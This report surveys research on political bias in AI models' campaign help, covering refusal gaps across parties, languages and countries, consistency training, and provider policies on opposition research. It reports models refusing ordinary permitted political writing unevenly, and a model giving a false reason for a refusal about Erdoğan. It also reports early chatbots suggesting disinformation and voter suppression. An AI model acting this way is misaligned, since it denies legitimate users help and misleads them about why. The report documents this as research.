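If a Biden campaign had asked equally often for Biden's positives and Trump's negatives, the models would have refused about 16% of its requests. They would have refused about 28% of requests from a Trump campaign that asked equally often for Trump's positives and Biden's negatives. When the models did answer, they averaged 170 words on the benefits of Biden's policies and 147 on the benefits of Trump's.

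Potter and colleagues used an automatic detector to count refusals. They hid the candidates' names from it after noticing that it was more likely to label answers about Trump as refusals. Any audit that counts refusals with software needs a similar precaution. But their questions were ones a curious voter might ask, and a model might respond differently to a request to write a speech.

Newer models have replaced all the models in both studies. The pattern had exceptions even among the old models. *Do LLMs Track Public Opinion* (2026) reports that Claude 3 Haiku declined to predict exit-poll answers about Kamala Harris but not about Trump.

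Some recent evidence suggests that the older pattern persists. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) describes an experiment in which models received political questions with a short biography of the user. The models refused the same question more often when the biography suggested that the user was conservative. In Meta's Llama models, refusal rates varied by 8 to 17 points with the user's ideology or race, but by only 2 to 6 points with gender, age or education.

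Refusals by the commercial models depended heavily on the topic. On the first attempt, Claude Haiku 5.5 refused 72% of the questions about abortion but only 2.5% of those about Ukraine. Gemini refused 30% of the abortion questions and GPT-6 Luna 17%. If campaign requests follow the same pattern, a small religious party that campaigns mainly on abortion would be refused far more often than a party that campaigns on defence, even if the model had no bias towards either party.

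### Matched requests for the left and the right

Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, looked for bias that a reader would miss in any single answer. They chose 50 pairs of subjects, such as Bernie Sanders and Donald Trump, or gun control and Second Amendment rights. They asked each model to describe or argue how each subject was good, bad, right and wrong, in five wordings, for a total of 1,000 paired prompts. In one example, GPT-5.5 wrote a long critique of Christianity but declined to write "a blanket attack on Islam", offering to criticise particular doctrines and movements instead.

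The answers are scored in two ways. For Sentiment Consistency, a grading model compares the two answers in a pair and checks for 38 techniques, such as putting only one side's terms in scare quotes or casting doubt on only one side's facts. It then marks the pair as showing no, slight or frequent bias. For Helpfulness Consistency, the grader marks each answer separately as helpful, partly helpful or unhelpful, and the score is the average.

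Despite its name, Helpfulness Consistency can't detect unequal help. A model that always helped the left and never the right would score 50%, the same as a model that half-helped both.

The two scores are meant to be read together. A model that hedges everything can do well on Sentiment Consistency but be of little use. Phan and colleagues consider a model's answers manipulative if it adopts whatever slant the user requests, even though such a model is helpful. But a party that requests a leaflet wants that slant, and providing it is fair if every rival can get the same help. A low Sentiment Consistency score is therefore less concerning in campaign work than when a voter asks for information.

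GPT-5.5 scored 38% for Sentiment Consistency and 76% for Helpfulness Consistency. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 41% and 73%, and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 39% and 64%. Claude's helpfulness score was 90% when the prompt began "Argue that", but only 39% when it began "Tell me how". Campaign staff usually ask for an argument, so they may get more help than the overall score suggests.

Some of the pairs are also poor matches. One pair is Hasan Piker, a left-wing streamer, and Nick Fuentes, a white nationalist. A model could describe both men accurately and still use a different tone for each, so not every difference is bias.

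Phan and colleagues also ran Anthropic's public set of paired requests, whose persuasive essays are closer to campaign work.

| Model | Pairs treated even-handedly | Refusals | Answers with opposing perspectives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 91% | 8% | 37% |
| GPT-5.5 | 90% | 1% | 37% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90% | 3% | 42% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 82% | 7% | 27% |
| Grok 4.3 | 53% | 10% | 30% |

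The top three are effectively tied, because chance could move each score by about 1.6 points either way even if the researchers used all 1,350 pairs in Anthropic's set. Grok is clearly worse, with nearly half its pairs uneven, but the score doesn't show which side got the worse answers.

The refusal column averages the two sides, so the gap between them can be at most twice the figure shown, which would happen if all the refusals fell on one side. That maximum is about 2 points for GPT-5.5, about 6 for Claude, 16 for Gemini and 20 for Grok. Gemini's gap is probably no more than 9, because only 9% of its pairs were uneven. Even at their maximums, the gaps for GPT-5.5 and Claude would be a clear improvement on the 12-point gap implied by the 2024 study, although the two tests used different questions.

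Gemini refused far more often than GPT-5.5 but was just as even-handed, so a model can be cautious without being partisan. Frequent refusals still leave more campaigns without the text they requested, and the hedging shown in the fourth column also matters to them.

### Training a model to be consistent

Phan and colleagues then tried to fix the problem in Qwen3-14B, a small open-weight model. They used reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, a judge scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. They needed only about 1,000 prompts.

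Half the prompts asked how good or how bad some left-wing or right-wing position was. The judge rewarded full answers and penalised refusals and hedging, whichever side the question favoured. The other half simply said "Tell me about" a disputed topic. For each topic, Gemini 3.1 Pro had already written one answer with a hidden left-wing slant and one with a hidden right-wing slant. The judge placed the new answer on a scale from 1 (left) to 5 (right), using those two as guides, and calculated:

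reward = balance × helpfulness

The reward is the balance score multiplied by the helpfulness score. Balance scores 4 at the midpoint of the scale, 2 one step away and 1 at either end. Helpfulness scores 3 for a substantial answer, 1 for a noncommittal one and 0 for a useless one. A balanced, substantial answer therefore gets 12 and a balanced but noncommittal one gets only 4, which keeps the model from getting a high reward by avoiding a position.

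After training, the model's Sentiment Consistency rose from 21% to 62% and its Helpfulness Consistency from 52% to 95%. On Anthropic's paired requests, its even-handedness rose from 82% to 98%, and its refusals fell from 4% to none. A provider that wanted its model to treat the American left and right more evenly could probably do so with few resources.

Extending this to eight parties would take more work. A scale from a left-wing answer to a right-wing one has no obvious place for a farmers' party, or for a party that is left-wing on welfare and conservative on migration. Phan and colleagues expect the method to work in multiparty systems with local topics, but didn't test it there. The half of the training that rewards helpfulness would be easier to adapt, because a judge could reward a usable leaflet the same way for each party.

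### Why Claude scores both 90% and 95%

Anthropic reported in April 2026 that Claude Opus 4.7 scored 95% for even-handedness, five points higher than Phan and colleagues found with requests from the same dataset. Both figures can be right, because a score also depends on who grades the answers and how the model is set up.

Anthropic's published method uses a Claude model as the grader, whereas Phan and colleagues used GPT-5.5. When Anthropic compared Claude with an earlier OpenAI grader, it couldn't calibrate the two perfectly. The Claude grader used the probabilities of possible verdicts, but the OpenAI grader gave only a verdict, so they had no common threshold for calling a pair even.

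Changing the grader can move a score by far more than five points. When Phan and colleagues had four models grade the same answers from their test, Claude Opus 4.7's helpfulness score was 64% with GPT-5.5 as the grader, 57% with Claude itself, 50% with Gemini and 45% with DeepSeek. Graders may also favour their own answers. On the average of the two consistency scores, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek each came first among six commercial models when it was the grader, though GPT-5.5's lead was only 0.2 points.

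The system prompt may also account for some of the difference. Phan and colleagues left Claude.ai's instructions on political neutrality out of their main tests. When they added the instructions and repeated their own test, Sentiment Consistency rose from 39% to 51% and Helpfulness Consistency fell from 64% to 52%. Many answers went from fully helpful to partly helpful, so leaflets written in the consumer app may be more hedged than those written through the developer interface.

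Anthropic has good reason to want a high score. Fortune (2025) reported that David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, had publicly accused the company of pushing liberal ideology. This motive doesn't make the 95% wrong. But scores are comparable only when one grader has marked every model under the same conditions, so Anthropic's 95% for Claude can't be fairly compared with the 90% that GPT-5.5 got in the other test.

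### Six models and eight Swedish parties

Sweden has eight parties in parliament, and its September 2026 election prompted the largest test of AI political writing in a multiparty system. For *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance*, Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2026) took 97 policy propositions from online questionnaires that match voters to parties and added ten of their own. They combined each proposition with 77 writing tasks, including speeches, press releases, manifestos and social media captions. They worded each request three ways, once neutrally, once calling the proposal a good idea and once calling it a bad idea. About a month before the vote, they sent the resulting 24,717 Swedish prompts to each of six models.

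The models refused only 0.9% of prompts overall. DeepSeek V4 Pro refused most often, at 2.9%, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.6 at 0.9%. Grok, Gemini, ChatGPT and Mistral had lower rates. DeepSeek also returned nothing for 7% of its prompts, nearly always after reaching its length limit. The researchers counted these as missing data rather than refusals, but a press officer who asked for a speech would be left without one either way.

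A model with a low average refusal rate could still treat parties unequally. Claude's 0.9% comes to about 220 refusals, and each proposition appeared in 231 prompts, so Claude could have refused nearly everything on one party's main issue and nothing else. The results rule out the worst cases, since no model refused as many as half of the neutral requests on any proposition.

The models argued against proposals more reliably than they argued for them. When the prompt called a proposal a bad idea, between 97% and 99% of the answers argued against it. When the prompt called it a good idea, between 83% and 93% argued for it, and the rest were mostly balanced, opposed or refusals. ChatGPT had one of the widest gaps, with 98% when opposing and 83% when supporting. If this carries over to campaigns, a party that proposes a change will get hedged text more often than a party that opposes it.

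Bruinsma and colleagues also compared the models' answers to the neutral prompts with the parties' own positions, using a scale from −2 for complete disagreement to +2 for complete agreement. The Social Democrats were closest to all six models, at an average distance of 1.45 to 1.52. But the differences between parties were small, and none of the 28 pairwise comparisons between parties was significant for any model after correction for multiple comparisons.

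This is reassuring, but it doesn't prove that the models are equally close to every party. With 97 propositions, the test could miss a moderate difference. Grok's average distance was 1.49 from the Social Democrats and 1.92 from the Left Party, which doesn't look trivial. The measure also makes parties with firm views look further away, even when the model has no leaning. A model that gave perfectly balanced answers would score 0 on every proposition, which is a distance of 1 from a party that mildly agreed and 2 from a party that completely agreed.

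The models sometimes differed widely on single issues. When asked neutrally about making health and school staff report undocumented migrants, Grok averaged +1.2 and the other five models averaged about zero. This difference would matter to a voter who asked for an essay without giving an opinion, but less to a party, which states its position in the request.

An AI model classified all the Swedish answers, and the researchers had not finished checking its classifications against those of human coders. More importantly, the prompts named issues but no parties. The study is good evidence that current models will write about almost any mainstream Swedish policy, but it can't show whether they would respond differently to a request from the Sweden Democrats, a nationalist party.

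### What changes when the party's name is hidden

A party's name seems to affect how some models describe its views. In *Polistemics*, Peters, Hollbeck and colleagues (2026) gave three models short statements of the positions that seven German and eight Dutch parties took before their countries' 2025 elections. In a setup much like a name-swap test, they asked the models to explain each position, first with the party's real name and then with a label such as "Party A".

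When given the parties' real names, the models did well for all the German parties, with overall scores between 94% and 99%. Their main weakness was toning down the parties' language. The far-right AfD was the strongest outlier on this measure, and its results improved most when its name was hidden, while the Social Democrats' results changed least. The effect was clearest in GPT-5.4.

Three problems weaken this evidence. Hiding the names didn't produce the same effect for the Dutch parties. The three AI judges disagreed more about softened language than about other kinds of slant, and were unanimous in only 76% of cases. Before the test, another model had also rewritten the parties' statements, roughly doubling the density of words such as "extreme" and "massive" in the German texts. Some of what the judges counted as softening may therefore have brought the language closer to the party's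 original wording.

A calm tone also suits explaining a party to a voter better than it suits writing for the party. Still, if a model toned down leaflets in the same way, the AfD would get a milder text than it had asked for and, as with a silent omission, might not notice. A party could check by asking for the same leaflet without its name and comparing the two.

Party names can also matter when a request lacks information the model needs. When Peters and colleagues withheld the statements, the proper response was to report that the information was missing. Qwen3.6 Flash often answered from memory instead, and its score for Die Linke, a left-wing party, was 28 points lower than for the other German parties. This is another reason to paste a party's pledges into the request.

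### Unequal quality without a refusal

A model might also serve one party worse because it is less familiar with how that party writes. Lerner and Yvon (2026), in *Large Language Models are Perplexed by some Political Parties*, studied this using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts a text. For a text *t* made up of *L* tokens, which are words or parts of words, it is:

PPL(*t*) = 2^(−(1/*L*) log₂ *P*(*t*))

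*P*(*t*) is the probability the model assigns to the whole text. Lower perplexity is better, and a perplexity of 20 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it had been choosing among 20 equally likely tokens each time.

Lerner and Yvon tested ten models on party manifestos and parliamentary speeches in 37 languages. For manifestos in ten of the languages, they ranked five party families by how well each model predicted their texts, using a related measure that adjusts for length in characters. Last place earned 0 points and first place earned 4, so a model that treated the families equally would average 2 for each. Social democratic parties averaged between 3.0 and 3.3, depending on the model. Nationalist and radical-right parties averaged between 0.4 and 0.8, which means they came last in most languages.

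In the European Parliament, the models predicted the large centre-left and centre-right groups best and did worse on the Greens, the liberals, the far left and members without a group. The pattern therefore isn't simply that models predict the left better than the right, and smaller parties on both sides may have reason to complain.

A model could agree to translate a nationalist party's speech as readily as the Social Democrats' and still translate it less well. The models tended to produce worse translations for political groups whose texts had higher perplexity, meaning the texts were harder to predict. The correlation between perplexity and translation quality ranged from about −0.5 to −0.95, depending on the model and the quality measure, but it is based on only eight groups.

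The party rankings hardly changed when developers trained the models to follow instructions. Lerner and Yvon conclude that the differences come from the original training data. If so, a provider could remove every uneven refusal and still leave some parties with poorer texts. But the largest model they tested had 70 billion parameters, and today's leading models may write every party's style well enough that the difference is negligible. High perplexity may also mean only that a party uses unusual words, which the model could copy from a few samples in the prompt, so perplexity alone doesn't show whether the party's leaflet would be worse.

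### The audit that is missing

No published audit appears to have sent the same campaign requests on behalf of every party in a multiparty election. Phan and colleagues tested many models, but used pairs drawn from American and Western politics. Bruinsma and colleagues studied eight parties but didn't name them in the prompts. Peters and colleagues named the parties but asked for explanations instead of campaign material. None of these studies can show the refusal gap for eight parties, or the share of usable leaflets the worst-served party would get.

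Comparing leaflets that support each of eight parties would be affordable, since it would take about 4,480 prompts, less than a fifth of the number the Swedish researchers sent to each model. They already have suitable writing tasks and a record of each party's positions. They would need to put the party's name and pledges into each request and publish the results for each party separately. They would also need to send some requests more than once, because ChatGPT has both written and refused the same fundraising email on a single day.

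## Do refusals fall evenly on languages and countries?

A model that treats eight parties alike in English may still refuse one of them in Polish, or help parties in Chile more readily than parties in Turkey. Since 2024, researchers have found large differences between languages and between countries. English speakers haven't always had the most help, though much of the evidence on languages comes from voters' questions and is a poor guide to how models handle requests for leaflets. The evidence on countries comes from requests much closer to campaign work. Several models are less likely to criticise rulers where the law punishes criticism.

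### Election filters in 2024

The early differences came from filters that companies added quickly under pressure. *Chatbots*, by Romano, Stanusch and colleagues, describes tests that the research group AI Forensics ran around the European Parliament election of June 2024. The researchers began with ten prompts, nearly all campaign requests. The prompts included requests for a strategy to win farmers' votes, social media plans aimed at three age groups, and ways to dissuade people from voting.

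At first the chatbots answered and repeatedly recommended disinformation. Copilot suggested spreading false information about the EU through anonymous channels. When the Dutch television programme Nieuwsuur told the companies about this, Google and Microsoft added filters that blocked election prompts. Gemini's website then refused all ten prompts in English and Dutch, including the harmless one about farmers. Copilot soon began refusing election prompts too, but it still answered nine of the ten when the researchers asked in Polish.

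The new filters covered only the websites. In July 2024 the researchers sent the ten English prompts to three Gemini models and eight OpenAI models through the developer interfaces, and none of the 110 responses was a refusal. This difference between the websites and the interfaces favoured parties that could pay for a tool built on an interface, whatever their politics. Five of the models also explained how to discourage Dutch voters from voting, the one request that every version should have declined.

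Romano and colleagues then tested Copilot on a larger scale, with 100 questions a voter might ask, half about the EU election and half about the American one. They asked each question twice in each of ten languages, always from Dutch internet addresses.

| Language | EU questions blocked | US questions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| English | 90% | 96% |
| Polish | 80% | 68% |
| Italian | 74% | About 50% |
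| French | 72% | 74% |
| Spanish | 58% | About 50% |
| German | 28% | About 20% |
| Romanian | Under 30% | 64% |

The differences seem to arise partly because the filter reacted to particular words. In a smaller test in five languages, Copilot blocked 81% of questions that mentioned "European parliamentary" elections but only 62% of the same questions about "Euro" elections. Such a filter will treat languages differently if its vocabulary covers some better than others. The comparison between the two elections is less reliable, because several question pairs that the researchers list as equivalent are about different things.

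Romano and colleagues saw the low German figure as a failure to protect German speakers from false answers. A German party would have seen it as an advantage, since its staff could get answers that an Irish party's staff could not. Either way, Microsoft applied a much looser rule in German than in English without telling anyone.

Gemini's website was far more consistent. It blocked 98 of 100 questions in five languages, in line with the election limits Google had announced. ChatGPT had no election filter. These results are out of date, because Google has since lifted much of its restriction and all three companies have replaced their models.

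In *Evidence of political bias in search engines and language models*, a later study of the same election, Damião, Almeida and colleagues (2026) asked ChatGPT and Copilot four questions, including whom to vote for, in the main languages of Austria, Germany, Ireland, Poland and Portugal. They report that refusal rates varied substantially between countries and, again, between ChatGPT's website and its developer interface.

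This is weak evidence about the interface itself. The researchers collected the European website answers in June 2024 and the interface answers in June 2025, so a year of changes at OpenAI could explain the difference. The whole European part had only 128 answers. Each country's questions were in its main language, so most of the differences between countries could equally be differences between languages.

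### Ballot questions in four Swiss languages

Switzerland offers a cleaner test, because its government explains every federal ballot measure in German, French, Italian and Romansh. In *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, Barmettler (2026) told nine leading models to answer only yes or no to each of 48 measures from 2021 to 2026. Every model got the official text in all four languages and at three lengths: a short summary, the summary with background, and the full booklet with arguments on both sides.

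Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 98% of the questions with the short German summary, 54% in Romansh, and only 13% with the full German text. But more text doesn't always reduce refusals. When Barmettler gave Gemini a German questionnaire that matches voters with candidates, with arguments for and against each proposal, it refused 84% of the questions.

Grok 4.20 refused 50–73% of the French questions and 22–27% of the German ones when given the longer texts, but under 9% everywhere else. Mistral Large refused 42% of the short questions in Romansh, which about 60,000 people speak regularly.

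Some of these may not have been refusals in the ordinary sense, because Barmettler counted any ambiguous answer, or any answer of several paragraphs, as a refusal. Grok may have written too much after reading a long text. Mistral may have struggled with Romansh, since it voted yes on 17% of the measures in German but on 82% of those it answered in Romansh. The versions in the other three languages also kept the title and date of each vote in German.

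More importantly, these questions ask the model to vote, not to help a campaign that has already chosen its side. A provider can reasonably stop its model from taking sides in a referendum while still letting it write leaflets for both sides. The 98% figure therefore doesn't predict how Gemini would respond to a request for a German leaflet.

Gemini went from nearly always refusing to usually answering when Barmettler changed only the amount of text about the same measure. That instability might carry over to campaign requests. If it does, a party that pastes in its whole programme could get a leaflet while a rival that sends two lines gets a refusal. A Swiss party could also get a leaflet in German but be refused one in French. An auditor could check for this by requesting leaflets for and against each of the 48 measures in all four languages, using the booklets Barmettler has already collected.

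### How much language matters

In *Clash of Languages*, Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues (2026) came closer to campaign work by asking models to argue for a side. They had 11 models write about each of 14 topics, such as immigration and public transport, in 16 languages. For every combination of model, language and topic, they collected ten passages in favour of a position, ten against it and ten neutral ones, for a total of about 74,000 passages across 2,464 combinations.

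The researchers first looked at the neutral passages. They used software to convert each passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. They then trained a simple classifier to tell apart the passages for and against that one model had written on one topic in one language. The classifier scored each neutral passage between −1 (resembling the case against) and +1 (resembling the case for). The researchers standardised and averaged these scores to get what they call the neutral point. Because each model writes both sides itself, nobody has to decide what counts as left or right in Thai politics.

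The researchers then calculated how much of the variation in these scores came from each source.

| Source of variation | Share of the total |
|---|---|
| Differences among the ten prompts in a combination | 88.0% |
| Language, alone or together with topic | 7.4% |
| Topic alone | 3.1% |
| Everything involving the model | 1.4% |

Language matters about five times as much as the choice of model, based on comparing the second row with the fourth. Nearly all of the language effect depends on the topic, so no language is consistently more conservative. Compared with the average for each topic, neutral text on immigration leaned towards the case for it in German and French, and towards the case against it in English. German and English also leaned in opposite directions on healthcare. The models largely shared this pattern, so a party that disliked the slant in its own language would gain little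 by switching to another company's model.

Wording, shown in the first row, accounts for about twelve times as much variation as language (88.0 ÷ 7.4), which limits what anyone can conclude from these results. The ten prompts in each combination made the same basic request in different words, with a different genre, aspect of the topic or verb. When the researchers turned off random sampling for five models, the share in the first row hardly changed, so chance in the models' writing isn't the main cause. If a journalist sends one request in German and one in English and gets different answers, the difference is probably due to phrasing.

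Ten prompts per language are too few to judge a single model. Averaging over ten prompts reduces the figure in the first row to about 8.8%, which is still larger than the whole language effect. The pattern is reliable only because Amayuelas and colleagues averaged it over 11 models.

Translation may also explain part of the effect, since there was only one set of translations, by Claude Opus 4.7. Replacing one word of a neutral prompt with a near-synonym in the same language, such as "about" with "regarding", moved the neutral point by 0.16 on average. Changing the language moved it by 0.28 and changing the model by 0.09. A different translator could therefore have changed the results somewhat, though probably not enough to erase the language effect.

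For campaigns, the neutral point matters mainly in internal work. If a Swiss party's German-speaking and Italian-speaking offices each ask for an impartial briefing on immigration in their own language, the two briefings may have different slants. For leaflets, it matters more that the model argues the party's side equally well in every language.

### Less help for the case against

Amayuelas and colleagues also had Gemini 3 Flash judge 12,318 pairs of passages, one for a position and one against it, on whether the model had helped both sides equally. It graded 14.5% of the pairs as uneven. The case for the position got more help in 13.4% of all pairs, and the case against got more in 1.2%. Pairs were least often even on gender, immigration and climate change, where between 60% and 75% were.

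The 14.5% figure depends heavily on which model judges the responses. On a smaller set of the same pairs, Gemini rated 86% as even and GPT-5.4-mini rated 97% as even. The researchers examined 12 of the disagreements by hand and agreed with Gemini in 11, usually because the model being tested had produced text without making the requested argument. But 12 cases is a small sample, and no independent human graders checked the 14.5% figure.

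The models refused outright in only 790 responses, about 1% of the total. They refused to argue against a position 554 times, 2.86 times as often as they refused to argue for one (194 times). GPT-5.4-mini, Alibaba's Qwen-Plus and Solar-Pro-3, from the South Korean company Upstage, together accounted for 84% of the refusals. GPT-5.4-mini refused about 11% of requests to argue against a position and 5% of requests to argue for one. Qwen-Plus refused 4% and 0.3%, respectively.

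Gemini 3 Flash refused none of its 6,720 requests. The Gemini model that declined nearly all the short German ballot questions was a different one, but the contrast suggests that Google's models may write an argument for either side even where they won't vote.

These results differ from those of the Swedish study, in which models argued against proposals more reliably than for them. The likely reason is that the researchers asked models to oppose different things. The Swedish prompts concerned specific proposals, which mainstream parties do oppose. Amayuelas and colleagues asked for texts against "democratic governance", "medical services" and "school systems", which hardly any party campaigns against. A model that declines to argue against democracy isn't necessarily unfair to an opposition party that wants to stop a new tax.

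The concern is more serious on immigration, gender and climate, because real parties take the opposing side. A party that wants less immigration could well get a weaker text than a party that wants more. Other audits found gaps between parties that are consistent with this for some parties on the right. But the topics also included defence and national identity, where the case "against" would more often come from the left.

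The published refusal counts don't show how often the models refused in each language, so we can't tell from them whether a Turkish party gets refused more often than a German one. Hedging can be compared, and in all 16 languages texts against a position contained more caveats than texts for it, by between 0.18 and 0.71 points on a five-point scale. The gap was well above average in English and German and smallest in languages such as Swahili and Japanese. English-speaking campaigners against a policy were therefore among the worst treated on this measure. A provider that tested only in English would have found the problem but misjudged its size in other languages.

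### Criticising rulers who punish criticism

A party's country can affect whether a model refuses its requests, even when all the requests are in English. The clearest evidence comes from the Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026), the source of the 14% and 34% refusal rates that Calvert cites. The Board reviews Meta's decisions about posts and gets its money from a trust that Meta funded. One of the ten models it tested was Meta's.

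The Board requested its protest flyers and limericks in March 2026, five times each. It chose four targets in each of the ten jurisdictions: a named leader, an office such as "the President", an institution or ruling party, and the government in general. Five jurisdictions enforce laws against criticising the authorities: Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey. The other five, Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the UK and the US, have no such laws or rarely enforce them.

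The Board sent every request in English from an Australian internet address. It also turned off the cloud companies' optional content filters, so the refusals probably came from the models themselves. After allowing for differences between models, jurisdictions and targets, it found that the odds of a refusal were about 8.6 times as high for the restrictive group. The estimate is rough because there were only ten jurisdictions, and the true figure could plausibly be between 2.8 and 27.

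The averages hide large differences between models.

| Model | Refused, permissive jurisdictions | Refused, restrictive jurisdictions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16% | 59% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 7% | 35% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 4% | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 30% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 30% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23% | 24% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% |

GPT-5.2 was cautious everywhere, so it treated critics of different governments evenly. Llama and Gemini 3 Pro helped nearly every critic of a tolerant government but refused three in ten critics of a repressive one.

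Claude's figures may partly reflect Anthropic's old rules. Claude Opus 4.1, released in August 2025, refused 47.5% of the requests about Chile, Japan, the UK and the US. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released the following month, refused 7.5%. Anthropic lifted its general ban on campaigning between the two releases. The change may have helped American and British critics, but Sonnet still refused most requests about the restrictive countries.

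Taiwan is an exception to this pattern because it has free elections and protects political speech, yet Sonnet refused 47.5% of the requests about it and Opus refused 82.5%. A Taiwanese opposition party would have had more trouble getting help from these models than we would expect from the country's laws.

### What this means in Turkey and Thailand

Turkey is the case most relevant to election campaigns, because President Erdoğan leads a party and has repeatedly run for office. An opposition party there can hardly campaign without criticising him. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused four of the five requests for a flyer criticising Erdoğan by name. In one refusal it said it couldn't target any political figure, "regardless of country", but it wrote all five flyers against Donald Trump. Gemini 3 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick wrote all five against Erdoğan.

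A Turkish opposition party could therefore have got its flyer from another model, if it knew that others would help. If it believed Claude's explanation, it would have had no reason to look for another model and would have assumed that the governing party faced the same refusal.

Nobody knows whether Claude would have treated the governing party the same way. The Board requested criticism only of people and institutions in power, so its results can't show whether Claude refuses one Turkish party more often than another. If Claude had also declined to attack Erdoğan's challengers, it would have treated the two sides equally in that respect, although incumbents have other ways to reach voters. A simple test would be to request a flyer by the opposition against the president and another by his party against the opposition's candidate.

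Thailand is different because its king doesn't run for office. Sonnet and Llama refused all five requests for a flyer against him by name, and Gemini 3 Pro refused four. A Thai party can fight an election over wages or housing without mentioning the monarchy, so those refusals would affect only part of its campaign, though for some parties that part is important. Thailand's Constitutional Court dissolved Move Forward, the party that had won the most seats in the 2023 election, because it had campaigned to amend the law against insulting the monarchy. The Board didn't test requests for a leaflet supporting that policy. Such a leaflet would criticise a law rather than the king, but a model that has learned to avoid the subject may not make the distinction.

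Most models refused the protest flyers more often than the limericks, and some mentioned unrest or people's safety. They might be less likely to refuse a request for an election leaflet that doesn't mention a protest.

The Board used English so that a model's weak Thai or Khmer wouldn't distort the comparison. But most Turkish and Thai campaigns need text in their own languages, and models could be more or less cautious in those languages than in English. Amayuelas and colleagues included Turkish and Thai and checked every refusal by hand, so they could help show which by publishing their counts for each language.

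### Why models might refuse more in some countries

The Board couldn't determine the cause. It suggests that models may absorb bias from their training data, that later training may teach them caution, or that companies may deliberately restrict them because they worry about governments and legal liability. More than one of these could be true.

The first explanation has some support. *AI chatbots at risk of fueling government restrictions on online speech* (Tang, 2026) describes a separate study, published in Nature in May 2026, which found that government-influenced text in other languages can affect American models. ChatGPT said China generally isn't considered a democracy when asked in English, but said it depends on the definition when asked in Chinese. The researchers found no evidence that governments had set out to influence chatbots. Text in other languages can't fully explain the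 Board's results, because the Board wrote only in English. But English texts about Thailand often mention people who went to prison for insulting the king, and a model could learn from them that the subject is dangerous.

Training data alone is also unlikely to explain all the refusals. Gemini 3 Pro refused 30% of the requests about restrictive countries and Gemini 3 Flash refused none, although both come from Google. The Board thinks the more consistent refusals probably come from later training. If so, a company can change them without replacing most of its data.

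The models' explanations don't establish why they refused, as the Board warns. Gemini 3 Pro cited laws against insulting the monarchy in nearly all its refusals about the Thai and Cambodian kings, and other models cited safety or a general policy on world leaders. The models that cited such a policy weren't following one, since they wrote flyers against other leaders.

The best argument for these refusals is safety, because a person who hands out such a flyer in Bangkok could go to prison. That risk is a good reason to warn the user, but a poor one to refuse a party whose lawyers know the law better than the model does. It is an even weaker reason to refuse a user in Australia, who doesn't face that risk.

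Companies may still have to obey local law where they sell their services. The Board recommends that they tell users when a legal restriction has caused or influenced a refusal, and name the law and the country. It also wants them to disclose government requests that affect what their models write. With such a notice, a Turkish party would know whether the refusal came from Turkish law or the company's own rules, and could challenge the right one.

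## Can opposition research be handled evenly?

All parties have pledges, so a model can write an equally good leaflet for each. Opposition research is harder to provide equally because politicians' records differ. The same careful search may find a great deal against one candidate and almost nothing against another. A provider can make its model search equally hard for every party and require the same standard of proof, but it can't promise each campaign the same amount of damaging material.

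### From voting records to private lives

Suppose the farmers' party wants to unseat the housing minister and asks a model to summarise her voting record, check a claim she made, write a memo contrasting her with its own candidate, draft an attack advert and look into her private life. The main providers have no specific rule for opposition research, so their general rules on privacy, defamation and deception apply.

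The voting record is the easy case. OpenAI lets campaigns summarise public records for internal use, and Anthropic and Google have no rule against it. The *Acceptable Use Policy* (2026) of SpaceXSI, the company behind Grok, has no rule on campaigning. All four companies also let a party check whether the minister built the 10,000 homes she announced.

The contrast memo can mislead even if every sentence in it is true, for example by listing the minister's three votes against rent relief and omitting her four votes for it. Anthropic forbids misleading information about candidates, and SpaceXSI forbids portraying people "in a false light". Because contrast memos are selective by nature, the sensible reading of these rules is that a party may choose its topics but may not hide votes that would reverse the memo's point.

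OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) allows political content for a broad audience whichever politician it concerns, so the model may write a script for the attack advert against the minister for a person to read. The party may not, however, use the model to produce adverts at scale. OpenAI and SpaceXSI both prohibit defamation (broadly, false statements that damage someone's reputation). Google goes further and forbids content that facilitates "the insulting of others", with possible exceptions where the public benefit outweighs the harm. Anthropic forbids using Claude to shame or humiliate individuals. Read literally, Google's and Anthropic's rules would exclude a lot of ordinary campaigning, since an advert about a broken promise is meant to embarrass the person who broke it.

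The rules are strictest about private life. OpenAI's model should give out an official's office phone number but not her personal one, and should withhold sensitive information even if it is available online. OpenAI also forbids users to build profiles from people's private information without their authorisation. Google prohibits tracking people without their consent, and SpaceXSI prohibits stalking and doxing (publishing someone's private details to expose them).

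Anthropic bans collecting health data or non-public contact details without permission. It also bans compiling dossiers on people in order to "harass, intimidate, surveil, or cause harm to the target". Opposition research is supposed to harm the target's chances of election. If that counts as harm, even a file of a minister's votes would break the rule, which Anthropic almost certainly doesn't intend. The same section makes an exception for journalism but doesn't mention campaigns, so a reporter searching court records for a politician's bankruptcies is more clearly allowed than a party researcher doing the same search. Anthropic could fix this by stating that losing votes over public conduct doesn't count as harm.

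### Twelve controversies against three

In a hypothetical race, Hall and Reyes are running for the same seat. Hall has been in parliament for twenty years, and reporters and official inquiries have documented twelve controversies about her. Reyes has been a local councillor for two years and has three documented controversies. Each campaign asks the same model for a file on the other candidate.

| Provider's approach | File on Hall, for Reyes's campaign | File on Reyes, for Hall's campaign |
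|---|---|---|
| Equal output, three items each | 3 of 12 controversies | All 3 |
| Equal output, twelve items each | All 12 | All 3, plus 9 trivial or false items |
| Equal effort | All 12 | All 3 |
| Blanket refusal | Nothing | Nothing |

Requiring the same number of findings on each candidate fails whichever number the provider picks. If the number is three, the model has to withhold nine true findings about Hall, and someone has to decide which nine. If it is twelve, the model has to pad the file on Reyes with parking tickets, rumours or made-up claims.

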